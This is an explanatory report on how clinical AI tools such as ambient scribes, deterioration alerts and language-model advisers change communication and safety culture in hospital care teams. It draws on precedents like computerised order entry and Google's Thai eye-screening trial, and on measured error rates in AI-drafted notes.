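# How clinical AI changes communication, professional culture and patient safety in care teams

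## Clinical AI tools and the care teams that use them

Clinical AI tools are programs that learn from data and produce predictions, text or advice for use in patient care. Hospitals usually adopt one for a single job, such as drafting a doctor's note or spotting a patient who is getting worse. A care team is the group of nurses, doctors, pharmacists, trainees and others who share responsibility for a patient. Its members learn much of what they know about the patient from one another, so a tool that takes over one person's task can also change what a colleague hears, how soon, and from whom. Some of these changes help patients and others put them at risk.

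### Two days on a ward

Following one patient is the easiest way to see where clinicians depend on one another. The patient here is an invented but ordinary 66-year-old woman with pneumonia. In the trial *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward*, the patients' average age was about 66, pneumonia was among the most common diagnoses, and each team of doctors had about 21 patients on its list.

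She arrives in the emergency department on Monday afternoon. A doctor examines her, orders a chest X-ray and blood tests, and finishes work before the results come back. A colleague takes over, reads the results and arranges her admission to a medical ward. The change of doctor is a handoff, the transfer of information and responsibility for a patient from one clinician or team to another. *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* covers 21,136 emergency visits in Québec City that ended in admission, 50.6% of which included at least one handoff between emergency doctors. Handoffs were not significantly linked to deaths in hospital (risk ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.30), but the interval doesn't rule out a modest harm.

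On a ward round, a senior doctor may change a patient's antibiotic, ask for physiotherapy and move on, leaving a junior doctor to write the note. For *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten first-year doctors at an Irish hospital where first-years write all the ward-round notes and discharge summaries. They often finished the notes hours after the round, and one said it could be the afternoon by then. Until the note is written, the nurse, physiotherapist and pharmacist know the plan only if somebody tells them.

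A nurse who has watched a patient all day notices that she is breathing faster than in the morning and calls the junior doctor, who can change the treatment but has seen her for perhaps five minutes. Nurses and doctors provide about 90% of hospital patients' care, according to *Stakeholders' Perceptions of How Nurse–Doctor Communication Impacts Patient Care*, which also cites a 2017 review linking better communication between the two professions to fewer medication errors and pressure ulcers. That is an association, and good staffing might account for both the better communication and the better outcomes.

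The junior doctor is unsure and rings someone more senior. This is escalation, a call for more senior or more specialised help because a patient may be getting worse. If the patient kept deteriorating, the ward would call the hospital's rapid response team, which comes to the bedside. Each of these calls requires someone to interrupt a person with more authority.

Oxygen helps, and she stays on the ward. In the evening the day staff hand her over to the night staff. In *Bedside shift report*, nurses described having about 30 minutes to hand over five or six patients, or roughly five minutes each. Doctors often hand over separately. Of the 53 studies in the review *Technological Solutions to Improve Inpatient Handover in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, 21 looked at doctors alone, 10 at nurses alone and only 5 at both together, though this may reflect researchers' choices as much as hospital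 practice. The night staff then have fewer colleagues to consult. In *Patterns of interactions among ICU interprofessional teams*, intensive care doctors reported an average of 3.44 interactions with a patient's team on day shifts and 1.66 at night.

On Wednesday afternoon she goes home. A junior doctor writes a discharge summary for her general practitioner, who will rely entirely on it to know what happened during her stay. One of the Irish doctors said that a complex summary could take 30 minutes or more, and that three or four patients could leave in a day.

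### Four kinds of tool

Documentation tools, which include ambient scribes and summarisers, write or condense the text in a patient's record. An ambient scribe records a clinical conversation and drafts a structured note. The clinician who held the conversation has to correct and approve the draft before others read it in the record. A summariser produces a shorter version of a patient's existing notes and results, for example for a nurse starting a shift or for a discharge letter. The reader of a summary has often never met the patient, and so is badly placed to notice what it leaves out.

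Deterioration models use the health record to estimate how likely a patient is to get seriously worse. Sepsis alerts do the same for one condition, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Both calculate a risk score from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries, and trigger an alert when the score is above a set threshold. At Stanford Hospital, the system collects patient data from the record every 15 minutes and notifies the care team, according to McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*. Each hospital makes the important decision of whether alerts go to the nurse, the doctor, both, or the rapid response team. The score also depends on nurses' work, since a model cannot use a breathing rate that nobody has entered.

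Image-reading programs analyse an X-ray, scan or photograph and mark a suspicious area, give a probability or suggest a label. The radiologist or other specialist who interprets the image usually sees this output, while ward staff see only the specialist's report. Developers typically train these programs on images that experts have labelled. Feske-Kirby, Shojania and McGaffigan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, give the example of tens of thousands of images of moles that most dermatologists on a panel had judged benign or malignant. They point out that such a program has a known accuracy on its specific task, whereas a text-generating model answers questions for which it had no expert-checked training answers.

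Language-model advisers take a typed question, sometimes with a patient's details, and return a written answer. The best known in American medicine is OpenEvidence, which is free to verified clinicians. It searches a store of journals and guidelines, then composes an answer from what it finds and what the model already contains. Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, found that hospitalists, who look after general inpatients, used such tools mainly for lists of possible diagnoses, treatment options and unusual questions, such as those about a drug's rare side effects. Usually only the person who asked sees the answer, and colleagues may not know that anyone asked.

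Clinicians often introduce these advisers themselves. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, formally integrated OpenEvidence after its clinicians had already started using it, according to Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026). Mount Sinai, also in New York, announced in March that it would put the service inside its health record for doctors, nurses and pharmacists, according to Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026).

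### How many hospitals and clinicians use them

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) gives the best national count, based on answers from 2,203 American hospitals between April and October 2025. Of these, 81% reported using some form of AI. Generative AI, the kind that writes text, was used by 77%, up from 32% a year earlier, and had overtaken predictive AI, used by 69%. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covered 1,692 doctors in January and February 2026, allows a rough comparison between the AI hospitals have and the AI doctors use.

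| Kind of tool | Hospitals reporting it, 2025 (Richwine and colleagues) | Doctors reporting the nearest use, 2026 (American Medical Association) |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation tools (ambient scribes and summarisers) | 73% (ambient scribes); 33% (summaries for nursing handoff) | 28% (billing codes, charts or visit notes); 28% (chart summaries) |
| Deterioration and sepsis alerts | 70% (any risk prediction for inpatients) | no separate figure |
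| Image readers | 55% | no separate figure |
| Language-model advisers | 54% (all clinical decision support, predictive or generative) | 39% (summaries of research and standards of care) |

The two columns measure different things. A hospital can answer yes when only one department has a scribe, and many of the doctors work in private practices. Yang and Graetz (2026) estimated in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* that 62.6% of hospitals on the Epic record system had adopted an ambient scribe by June 2025, but they counted every hospital in a health system that had adopted one, even if the rollout was partial. These figures are good evidence that most hospitals have the tools, but rather weak evidence of how many patients' notes or alerts the tools affect.

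The Association's headline that over 80% of doctors currently use AI also needs correcting, because its 81% figure includes the 9% of doctors who were uncertain which AI tools their practice offered. Only the other 72% had worked at least one use of AI into their practice.

Estimates of AI use among nurses vary even more with the question asked. For *Transparency and trust for AI in nursing*, McKinsey surveyed 521 frontline nurses in February and March 2026. It found that 23% reported no use and about 2% said AI was part of everything they did. Heavy users made up 5% of nurses in acute hospitals and 21% of those in doctors' practices. Incredible Health, a company with its own marketplace data on health workers, surveyed 2,240 nurses and found that 44% used AI regularly, up from about 15% a year before. Only 8% said their employer had communicated a clear AI strategy for their role (HLTH,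 2026).

Hospital surveys can miss AI tools that clinicians use on their own. At the hospital that Bagla and colleagues studied in August and September 2025, 36 of 54 respondents used AI in clinical work, although the hospital had endorsed none of it. Most of those 36 used it less than a quarter of the time. Nationally, OpenEvidence grew from 355 active clinicians a month in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinicians with under ten years in practice asked 43.4 questions a month each, compared with 29.9 for those with twenty years or more. The OpenEvidence figures come from a study in the medical journal JAMA, which TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* summarises. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the co-authors, and the question counts don't show how often an answer changed a decision.

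### Accuracy and downstream effects

Accuracy is how correct a tool's output is, such as whether a note matches the conversation or whether patients with high risk scores later get worse. Anyone who has both the output and the facts can measure it by comparing them. A downstream effect is a change in work, relationships or outcomes beyond the task the hospital introduced the tool for, and finding one requires observing the people affected.

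Bracken and colleagues interviewed junior doctors in Ireland after having them run simulated orthopaedic ward rounds with an ambient scribe. One doctor said that he or she often ends up telling nurses and physiotherapists the plan in person because the notes haven't been written yet. If the scribe had the notes ready, the doctor said, "everyone would know the plan from 8am".

With an accurate note from an AI scribe, the nurse gets the plan hours earlier and doesn't have to find a doctor to ask what the team decided. But the note may also replace the spoken update, when the nurse could have mentioned that the patient had been confused overnight. Checking the note against the recording would not reveal that this information was never shared.

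The doctors mostly expected a benefit, in particular fewer repeated explanations. But they based this on a simulation, none of them had used a scribe before, and the researchers interviewed no nurses. On a real ward, the conversation might disappear, or it might become shorter and better because both people have already read the plan.

### Safety culture

*11 Tenets of a Safety Culture* (2017), from the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, defines safety culture as the product of beliefs, values, attitudes, perceptions, competencies and "patterns of behavior" that determine an organisation's commitment to safety. Behaviour is the easiest of these to observe on a ward. In practice, safety culture is the set of shared habits that determine whether people check, speak up and report. For example, a nurse compares the drug label with the patient's wristband even when she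 knows the patient well, a junior doctor rings a senior at three in the morning, and a pharmacist who catches a wrong dose reports it as a near miss, an error that could have harmed a patient but did not.

AHRQ PSNet's *Culture of Safety* (2019), a primer on a US government patient-safety site, calls safety culture "fundamentally a local problem". Units in the same hospital may rate their culture very differently, and managers may rate it higher than front-line staff do. Nurses in earlier surveys consistently complained that they could not report errors without blame. The primer traces weak culture partly to poor teamwork and to authority gradients, meaning the reluctance of junior people to challenge senior ones, and many of the local differences to relationships between professions. A tool that adds or removes conversations between nurses and doctors therefore affects relationships that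 safety culture depends on, and a hospital-wide average from a staff survey could easily hide the change.

### What "unpredictable" can mean

People often call the downstream effects of clinical AI unpredictable. The word covers at least three situations, and they have different remedies.

The effect of a clinical AI tool on a care team is sometimes unknown because nobody has measured it. Among US hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 82% evaluated its accuracy, 74% checked it for bias and 79% did some evaluation or monitoring after introducing it, according to federal figures reported by Healthcare Dive. A hospital could do all of this without checking whether nurses now call doctors less often, which somebody could measure by counting the calls before and after introducing the tool. Research has similar gaps. Yang and Graetz observe that most studies of ambient scribes cover short-term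 matters such as documentation time, after-hours work and clinicians' sense of burden, and they call for work on care processes and patient outcomes.

A tool's effect can also depend on local conditions, so a careful study in one place can give the wrong answer for another. *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation* describes a hospital of about 2,000 beds in Southeast Asia that tried a chatbot with its emergency doctors, judged the pilot a success, and in December 2023 launched it for doctors and nurses across the hospital. The pilot had included no ward nurses, so it could not show how they would use the chatbot. Maw, Pandita and Burden (2026), in *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI*, argue from the history of electronic health records that AI's impact will depend on how well it is implemented and how well the implementation fits the work, whatever the rate of use.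 Where that is true, the remedy is to measure the effect again at each new site.

Other effects appear only as people adapt to the tool. Souaid, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, followed a two-month pilot at the Mayo Clinic. Clinicians at first used the model largely for clinical reasoning and administrative tasks, but by the end had shifted towards documentation, summaries and research. The first survey had 20 responses and the second had 17, so some of the shift may only reflect who replied. Still, a hospital that assessed the model's safety as a diagnostic aid in the first week would have assessed a use that was already declining.

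Clinicians' checking can also become less careful over time. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, describes clinicians moving from making decisions to reviewing what an AI has produced, and warns that they may grow less vigilant when a tool rarely errs. This risk exists alongside automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. The agency draws on research about other kinds of automation, so the size of the effect on a ward is unknown. If vigilance does decline, a two-week trial will mostly have recorded clinicians who were still reading the output in full.

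## Why the effects of a new tool differ between hospitals

Researchers knew that a tool's effects depend on local conditions long before clinical AI. In the early 1980s Stephen Barley, an American sociologist, watched two Massachusetts hospitals start using CT scanners, which build cross-sectional pictures of the body from X-rays. Although the scanners were the same kind and the radiology departments were much alike, relations between the radiologists and the technologists, who run the machines, developed quite differently. Barley published the study in 1986 as *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring*.

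### Two radiology departments and one kind of scanner

Barley called the hospitals Suburban and Urban. He shadowed their staff before the scanners arrived and for nearly nine months afterwards, noting which kinds of exchange recurred. In *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation*, Black, Carlile and Repenning (2004) retell the study phase by phase and tally who knew what at each point.

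Suburban began with one radiologist and four technologists. The radiologist and two of the technologists had used CT before. The technologists ran the machine and explained their choices, and the radiologist either confirmed them or said what he preferred and often why. By the end of the third week they were solving problems together. Then, on day 21, five radiologists with no CT experience began rotating through the unit, and some of the technologists now knew more about the scanner than most of the doctors they worked under. The technologists taught the doctors discreetly. Radiologists asked technologists what a scan showed, which reversed the usual roles, and blamed them for equipment faults. Barley saw the radiologists become anxious about making a serious mistake, and then hostile. They withdrew to their office, and the technologists made the routine decisions alone.

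At Urban, two radiologists who knew CT began working with eight technologists who didn't. The radiologists gave orders without reasons, sometimes contradicted their own orders, and took over the controls. The technologists decided the doctors could say whatever they liked, so they kept asking what to do next. The radiologists took the questions as a sign that the technologists weren't trying to learn, and tightened their control. After four weeks the radiologists tried to break the dependence by staying in their office, but the technologists had never learned the reasons behind the orders, so they went there to ask and got derisive answers. Two weeks later the radiologists were back at the scanner. Things improved only around day 105, when the hospital moved out the four technologists whom the doctors thought least competent and brought in radiologists new to CT. These radiologists asked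 the technologists for help, and the two groups began to run scans together.

When doctors left the room, technologists gained independence at Suburban but became more dependent at Urban. Bringing in inexperienced radiologists worsened relations at Suburban but improved them at Urban.

Black and colleagues explain this by separating skill in operating the scanner from skill in reading its images. People learn to operate a machine by making decisions about it, and whoever already knows more usually gets to decide. In their simulation, doctors leave a procedure to the technologists if the technologists know how to do it, and do it themselves if only the doctors know how. The two groups divide procedures new to both according to how much each already knows, with a mild bias towards the more skilled. Even without that bias, doctors who knew three times as much as technologists would make three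 quarters of the new decisions and so get three quarters of the practice. Urban started with a wide gap, which this process maintained. Suburban started closer to balance, which in the simulation is where a new technology brings benefits fastest. The later trouble at Suburban also involved reading the images, because the technologists had started to do this work and the doctors' standing depended on it.

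The simulation reproduces Barley's observations, but Black and colleagues built it from those same observations, so the match isn't an independent test. Barley had also plotted the share of operating decisions that doctors made over time and concluded that the two departments handed decisions to technologists differently. *Same technology, different outcome?* (Hunter, 2010) re-analysed the data under other statistical assumptions and found that the departments did not differ in how fast they decentralised or in how many phases. This considerably weakens Barley's main finding. The conversations he recorded still differed, and these matter most for a care team. But with two departments and one observer, it's hard to say which difference in staffing produced which difference in behaviour.

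### Order entry: the best-documented precedent

With computerised order entry, doctors type prescriptions and test requests into a computer instead of writing them by hand. This gets rid of illegible handwriting, and by the early 2000s published studies had reported that it cut medication errors by up to 81%. However, a nurse or clerk used to handle paper orders on their way to the pharmacy or laboratory and could notice that something was wrong. *Guide to Reducing Unintended Consequences of Electronic Health Records* (Jones, Koppel et al., 2011) points out that typed orders go straight there.

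Ash, Berg and Coiera studied hospital systems separately in the United States, the Netherlands and Australia, and kept finding errors that the systems themselves seemed to foster. *Some Unintended Consequences of Information Technology in Health Care* (2004) sorts these into errors in entering and retrieving information, and errors in communication and coordination. The coordination errors came from treating communication as just the transfer of information. A doctor who has typed an order may assume that the nurse has seen it and will act on it, which Jones and colleagues call an "illusion of communication". The evidence from the three countries is qualitative, so it shows that such errors happen and how, but not how often.

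In *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (2005), Ross Koppel, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues studied the system doctors used to order drugs at one teaching hospital. Between 2002 and 2004 they surveyed 261 junior doctors, 88% of those who used the system, held five focus groups and 32 interviews, and followed doctors and nurses at work. They found that the system facilitated 22 kinds of medication error risk. Some came from what the screen displayed. Doctors mistook the sizes in which the pharmacy stocked a drug for dosage guidelines, so a stock of 10 mg tablets could make 10 mg look like the normal dose. Others came from how the system divided up the work. Ordering a new dose and cancelling the old one were separate steps, so a patient could end up receiving both. Reminders to renew antibiotics were still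 on the paper chart, where doctors ignored them. Three quarters of the junior doctors reported observing each of these risks, which the researchers took to mean that they occurred at least weekly.

Koppel's team measured reported risks, not harmed patients, and had no comparison with wards that still used paper. Carolyn Clancy, then the director of AHRQ, cautioned in *Patient Safety/Quality* that results from one hospital with one product might not apply across the industry. American Medical News (2005) reported that critics also objected that the system's design dated from the late 1960s. Those are fair objections to the list of 22 risks, since another hospital's pharmacy would stock other sizes and another vendor's screen would show them differently. They matter less for the underlying problem that a tired doctor will treat whatever number is on the screen as advice.

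### Child deaths in Pittsburgh and Seattle

The sharpest disagreement in this literature is about deaths. In *Pediatrics* in 2005, Yong Han and colleagues reported on the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which had introduced a commercial order-entry system hospital-wide in six days. Mark Del Beccaro and colleagues responded in the same journal in 2006 with figures from the intensive care unit of Seattle's children's hospital, which had bought the same vendor's product.

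| | Pittsburgh (Han and colleagues) | Seattle (Del Beccaro and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Children studied | 1,942 transferred from other hospitals | 2,533 admitted to intensive care, of whom 284 were transfers |
| Months compared | 13 before, 5 after | 13 before, 13 after |
| Death rate before | 2.80% | 4.22% |
| Death rate after | 6.57% | 3.46% |

In Pittsburgh, 36 of the 548 children admitted after the change died, compared with about 15 expected at the earlier rate. After adjusting for other risk factors, Han's team estimated that the odds of death were 3.28 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55). In Seattle, the change in mortality was not statistically significant. Mortality also fell, from 9.6% to 6.29%, in the small group of transferred children, who most resemble the Pittsburgh patients.

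Han's team attributed the outcome mainly to changes in how staff worked, rather than to software faults. Before the change, staff could write orders while the ambulance was still on its way, so that drugs were ready when a critically ill child arrived. Afterwards they could not enter an order until the child had arrived and the hospital had registered the admission. Writing an order by hand had taken seconds, but entering one on the computer could take a minute or two. Someone had to leave the bedside to do it, and doctors and nurses talked face to face less. The hospital had also moved its intensive care drugs to the central pharmacy, so nurses no longer had them at hand. A conference slide, AHRQ's *Cases (1) New HIT Changes Existing Social System* (2007), classes the Pittsburgh case as a change in communication between transport teams and the emergency room.

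Seattle's team attributed its better result to careful design, introduction and support. Dean Sittig, Joan Ash and others reviewed the Pittsburgh account in 2006 and also placed most of the blame on how the hospital had introduced the system. This is the most plausible explanation, but the two studies can't establish it. Each compares one hospital with its own past, so the effect of the software can't be separated from other changes made at the same time, such as the drug storage in Pittsburgh. The studies also covered different groups of children. Han's follow-up lasted only five months, so an unusual winter or the confusion of the first weeks could have dominated the result, which might have shrunk over a longer period. Christopher Longhurst and colleagues reported in 2010 that the death rate at Stanford's children's hospital fell by about 20% after it introduced order entry, but this was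 another before-and-after comparison. Reading only one of these three papers could mislead a hospital administrator about what order entry does to children.

### The tool, the work and the workaround

Harrison, Koppel and Bar-Lev (2007), in *Unintended Consequences of Information Technologies in Health Care*, drew on cases like these for a model called interactive sociotechnical analysis, which treats staff, their habits and their equipment as one system. Its central distinction is between a tool as its designers intended it and as people actually use it. Most of the problems come from the gap between the two, which changes over time because design and use alter each other.

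A Penn Medicine statement about the model gives an example. Some order-entry systems require a patient's weight before they accept an order for certain drugs. This is a reasonable safety feature, but it doesn't always fit existing work, because a doctor may need the drug before anyone has weighed the patient. The doctor then types an estimate, which the system can't mark as an estimate. Later, another doctor ordering a drug that needs an accurate weight finds the number and relies on it. The software hasn't malfunctioned, but the workaround has changed what a weight in the record means, including for colleagues who had no part in it.

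The last step in the loop is a change to the tool. AHRQ's slide *Cases (5) HIT-Social System Interactions Engender HIT Redesign* (2007) describes a case in which doctors resisted templates that made them choose a diagnosis from a fixed list. Their resistance forced a redesign that let them type freely. The redesigned tool then interacts with the existing work, and the loop continues. Doctors prefer free text, but it is harder to count and harder for other software to read.

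Workarounds can also shift authority. *Understand unintended consequences*, a US government guide that uses the model, describes an academic hospital where infectious disease fellows, doctors training in that specialty, had to review junior doctors' orders for broad-spectrum antibiotics. The hospital had not built the rule into the order-entry system, and some junior doctors waited until the fellows went off duty to prescribe the drugs, a practice known as "stealth dosing". The rule was still in force, but the fellows had lost much of their authority. The guide also describes a nursing home where the system blocked unusually large doses, so nurses ordered several smaller ones.

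The building and the other equipment are part of the loop too. One large hospital bought computers on wheels to avoid paying for one in every room, and ran into problems once staff started using them. At a small hospital, results from an outside laboratory ended up in the wrong patients' records because the two systems didn't fit together. Two hospitals that buy the same product therefore start with different staffing, rules, corridors and networks, and small initial differences can grow as people adapt, much as the skill gap at Urban sustained itself.

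The model's obvious weakness is that it is based on published cases, and people mostly publish cases in which something went wrong. It is good for organising an explanation after the fact, but a determined enough user could explain almost any outcome with it. It includes no estimate of how often a loop ends badly or how large the damage will be.

### An eye-screening system in Thai clinics

Google's attempt to screen for diabetic retinopathy in Thailand is an early AI example of the same loop. The disease damages blood vessels at the back of the eye and can cause blindness. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed the screening at eleven clinics in 2018 and 2019 and published their findings in 2020. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and around 200 retina specialists. Nurses sent photographs of patients' eyes to a specialist, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google's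 AI, which had matched specialists in laboratory tests, gave results within minutes.

As a sensible precaution, the developers designed the system to reject any eye photograph that wasn't good enough to judge. But only two of the eleven clinics had a dedicated room that staff could darken, and pupils shrink in bright rooms, which makes the photographs worse. In its first six months, the system rejected 393 (21%) of the 1,838 images that nurses put through it, including some that these experienced nurses thought were readable.

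Under the study's rules, a patient whose photograph the system rejected as unreadable had to see a specialist at another hospital, which could mean losing a day's work and making a journey they couldn't easily afford. Nurses retook photographs, which kept patients waiting and exposed their eyes to more bright flashes. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they expected it to lead to a pointless trip. The system also depended on an internet connection because it ran on a remote server. When the connection failed for two hours at one clinic, staff screened about 100 people instead of the 200 they had expected.

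This closely follows the pattern of the order-entry cases. The tool was designed for a dark room and a good connection, the clinics had neither, and the nurses found workarounds the developers hadn't planned. At about the same time, nurses at Duke University Hospital were doing similar unplanned work to fit Sepsis Watch, a sepsis alert, into daily care. The workaround also distorted the evidence, because if nurses steer away patients who live far from a hospital, the study is left with the patients for whom a false referral matters least. The system did speed things up when it worked. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2020 that Google was working with clinic staff on new routines, such as letting nurses use their own judgement in borderline cases, and that the developers could adapt the model to handle imperfect photographs better.

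Later results from Thailand were better. In 2022, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* on almost 8,000 patients at nine sites in the national screening programme. The system caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, against 85% for the retina specialists who checked the images, and the two raised about equally few false alarms. So the 2020 account describes a bad first encounter and shouldn't be read as a verdict on the technology. It is useful because the causes were so ordinary that anyone who had spent a morning in one of the clinics with the lights on could have predicted the problem.

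### How much can anyone foresee?

Harrison and Koppel said in the Penn Medicine statement that new systems interact with people, buildings and other technology in ways that "generate unpredictable developments". Jones and colleagues also call the consequences "unpredictable", but add that hospitals can learn a great deal from others' experience. That can only be true if the effects are partly predictable.

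The best evidence against the strong claim comes from a study by Emily Campbell and colleagues, published in 2006, of order entry at five American sites where the systems were long established. Health Imaging's *Lessons from early adopters* (2008), a report of a conference talk, states that 95 providers noted 79 adverse consequences, which the researchers sorted into nine types. Jones and colleagues' guide lists the same nine types, with these examples.

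| Kind of effect | Example with electronic records |
|---|---|
| More work for clinicians | Doctors spend longer on notes because the system demands more detail |
| Worse workflow | Orders skip the nurses and clerks who used to catch mistakes |
| Endless demands for changes | Users come to rely on the software and want new features |
| Paper that won't go away | Doctors annotate printouts, which then conflict with the electronic record |
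| Worse communication | A doctor doesn't speak to the nurse, assuming the nurse will see the order |
| Negative emotions | Doctors are frustrated by software that is hard to use |
| New kinds of error | Busy doctors enter data in a miscellaneous section |
| Shifts in power | IT staff and administrators gain power over doctors |
| Overdependence | Doctors can't remember standard doses when the system is down |

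The Thai clinics are a rough test of the 2006 list, since they used a different technology in a different country, with nurses instead of doctors. Several of the nine items on the list fit easily. Nurses had more work, patients moved through the clinic more slowly, and staff were frustrated. The system also rejected images that a nurse could read, a mistake that a specialist receiving them by email would rarely make. An evaluator with the list could have asked about each of these problems before the first patient arrived.

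Similar effects have appeared in other settings. In *Rethinking the electronic health record through the quadruple aim*, an analysis of ten major technology projects in Quebec found less contact between colleagues, including fewer informal talks in the corridor, and systems that didn't suit local practice. In Pennsylvania, staff filed 889 medication error reports in the first half of 2016 that named health technology as a contributing factor, according to *Perceptual Gaps Between Clinicians and Technologists on Health Information Technology-Related Errors*. The most common errors were missed, wrong and extra doses, and order entry was among the systems most often involved. Koppel's team had described how such a system could produce a double dose more than a decade earlier. The reports leave out errors that nobody noticed or wrote up, so the count is a poor guide to how often these errors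 happen, though it shows that they continued.

These categories are so broad that predicting them is of little use, since "more work for clinicians" and "new kinds of error" would fit nearly any change to a hospital. Campbell's team was also looking for adverse effects, so its list was bound to be negative. Ash, Sittig and Dykstra (2007), in *Categorizing the unintended sociotechnical consequences of computerized provider order entry*, spent seven months at four outpatient clinics and found both desirable and undesirable consequences. *Exploring Workarounds Related to Electronic Health Record System Usage* reports that Ash and her co-authors called the desirable ones "happy surprises". For instance, some doctors learned from the alerts, and some deliberately ordered the wrong drug so that the system would suggest the right one, which works only if the alert appears.

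The list becomes useful when someone applies it to a particular hospital. A manager who followed a few orders around the building could predict, for example, that a system sending orders straight to the pharmacy will remove a check, because the night nurse currently reads them first and catches some mistakes. This is a better prediction than "communication will get worse". In Pittsburgh, someone who had asked what the staff did while the ambulance was on its way could have discovered that the new system made that work impossible. They would still have had to guess how many children would be affected. Nobody could have predicted from the list or from watching the staff that deaths would more than double in one hospital's figures and fall slightly in another's.

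Effects that depend on people adapting are harder still to foresee. The staffing figures at Suburban might have prompted a worry, but nobody there could easily have foreseen that technologists would be reading scans for the doctors within weeks. Harrison and Koppel, in *Interactive Sociotechnical Analysis*, call such changes "emergent" because they develop while a system is being introduced and aren't visible beforehand. The practical question is how soon a hospital notices them. In the Penn Medicine statement, Harrison said that decision makers take "unnecessary risks" if they wait a year or two before evaluating a new system, and that evaluating it in real time lets them act while the damage is still small. Real-time evaluation also needs a record of how the work went before the tool arrived, so the research design has to start early. The Pittsburgh rollout took six days, so most of the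 time for finding out what it would disrupt came before it began.

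## AI-written notes, summaries and handoffs

Computerised order entry removed some of the people who used to read an order on its way to the pharmacy. Ambient scribes change how notes are written, because the doctor now corrects a draft produced by software. Hospitals buy scribes largely to save doctors' time, but the nurse, the pharmacist and the next doctor need a note that includes what they have to know and a chance to question the person who signed it.

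### How speech becomes a note

The clinician starts a recording on a phone or computer, normally after asking the patient's permission. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into a transcript, and most products also label who said what. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce fluent writing, then turns the transcript into a note under the usual headings, such as history, examination and plan.

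AI scribes can miss information that nobody says aloud. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) studied 17 family doctors in the Toronto area who had used scribes, and 14 of them described this problem. For example, patients point to the sore place and say "here". One doctor discussed weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure with a woman who had metastatic cancer. Neither mentioned the cancer because both already knew about it, so the draft note left it out. A colleague reading only that note would see weight loss with no obvious cause.

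Transcription adds its own errors. Rebecca Andrews, a doctor at UConn Health, points out in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* that "do" and "don't" are hard to tell apart. In the simulated ward rounds that Bracken and colleagues ran in Ireland, the scribe wrote "axial dressing" for Aquacel, a brand of wound dressing. A ward nurse would probably notice that mistake, but a missing "not" is harder to spot because the sentence still looks normal.

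The software can also attach a true statement to the wrong person. One of the Toronto doctors was seeing a man whose wife also had a sore leg, and the software put her symptom in his note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) lists a similar error from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, where a draft note listed the patient as taking an anxiety drug that the spouse was taking.

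Finally, the language model selects what to keep and phrases it, and at this stage it can add things that nobody said. One of Andrews's patients said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the scribe recorded her as a vegetarian. One draft at Davis included an instruction to increase a dose if symptoms improved, which contradicted the doctor's plan. Researchers call such invented content a hallucination. It is hard to spot because it is as well written as the rest of the note.

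### How often the drafts are wrong

The Davis pilot ran for two months in the summer of 2024. Its 31 doctors produced 7,545 notes with the scribe but rated only 356 of the drafts, each doctor judging drafts from their own clinic. The scribe left out something the doctor would have included in 18% of the rated drafts, included invented information in 11.5%, and got something from the conversation wrong or misattributed it in 9.3%. Two thirds of the drafts had no problems. The doctors also scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it, and 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error scoring 4 or 5. One wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. If the 356 drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained an error that serious before editing.

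It is less clear whether the doctors caught these errors. They changed a median of 9% of the words in the 960 notes for which the vendor could supply figures, and left 143 of those notes unchanged. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Doctors may have left the good drafts alone, but the pilot didn't compare the edits with the errors.

A small experiment at MedStar Health, a hospital group in the Washington area, found errors in a much larger share of notes. For *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025), researchers turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's part and a junior doctor read the physician's while one of two commercial scribes listened. The junior doctors then checked the drafts and found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 notes (70%). By comparison, doctors at Davis reported any concern in 32%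 of drafts.

Part of the gap probably comes from how the doctors checked for errors. The junior doctors at MedStar had just read the whole conversation, while the Davis doctors relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit and often after seeing other patients. Biro's team points out that omissions are the hardest errors to find this way. A doctor may recognise a wrong dose on reading it, but can only notice a missing detail by remembering it unprompted. Omissions were also the most common error at MedStar, making up 88 of the 127, so the 18% at Davis is likely to be an underestimate. On the other hand, MedStar's team counted irrelevant or misplaced text as an error, and actors reading a script may not speak the way patients do.

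The two MedStar products averaged about three errors a note but differed in the kinds of errors they made. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. The second product more often inserted irrelevant or misplaced text. A hospital that changes vendors may therefore need to tell staff to look for different mistakes.

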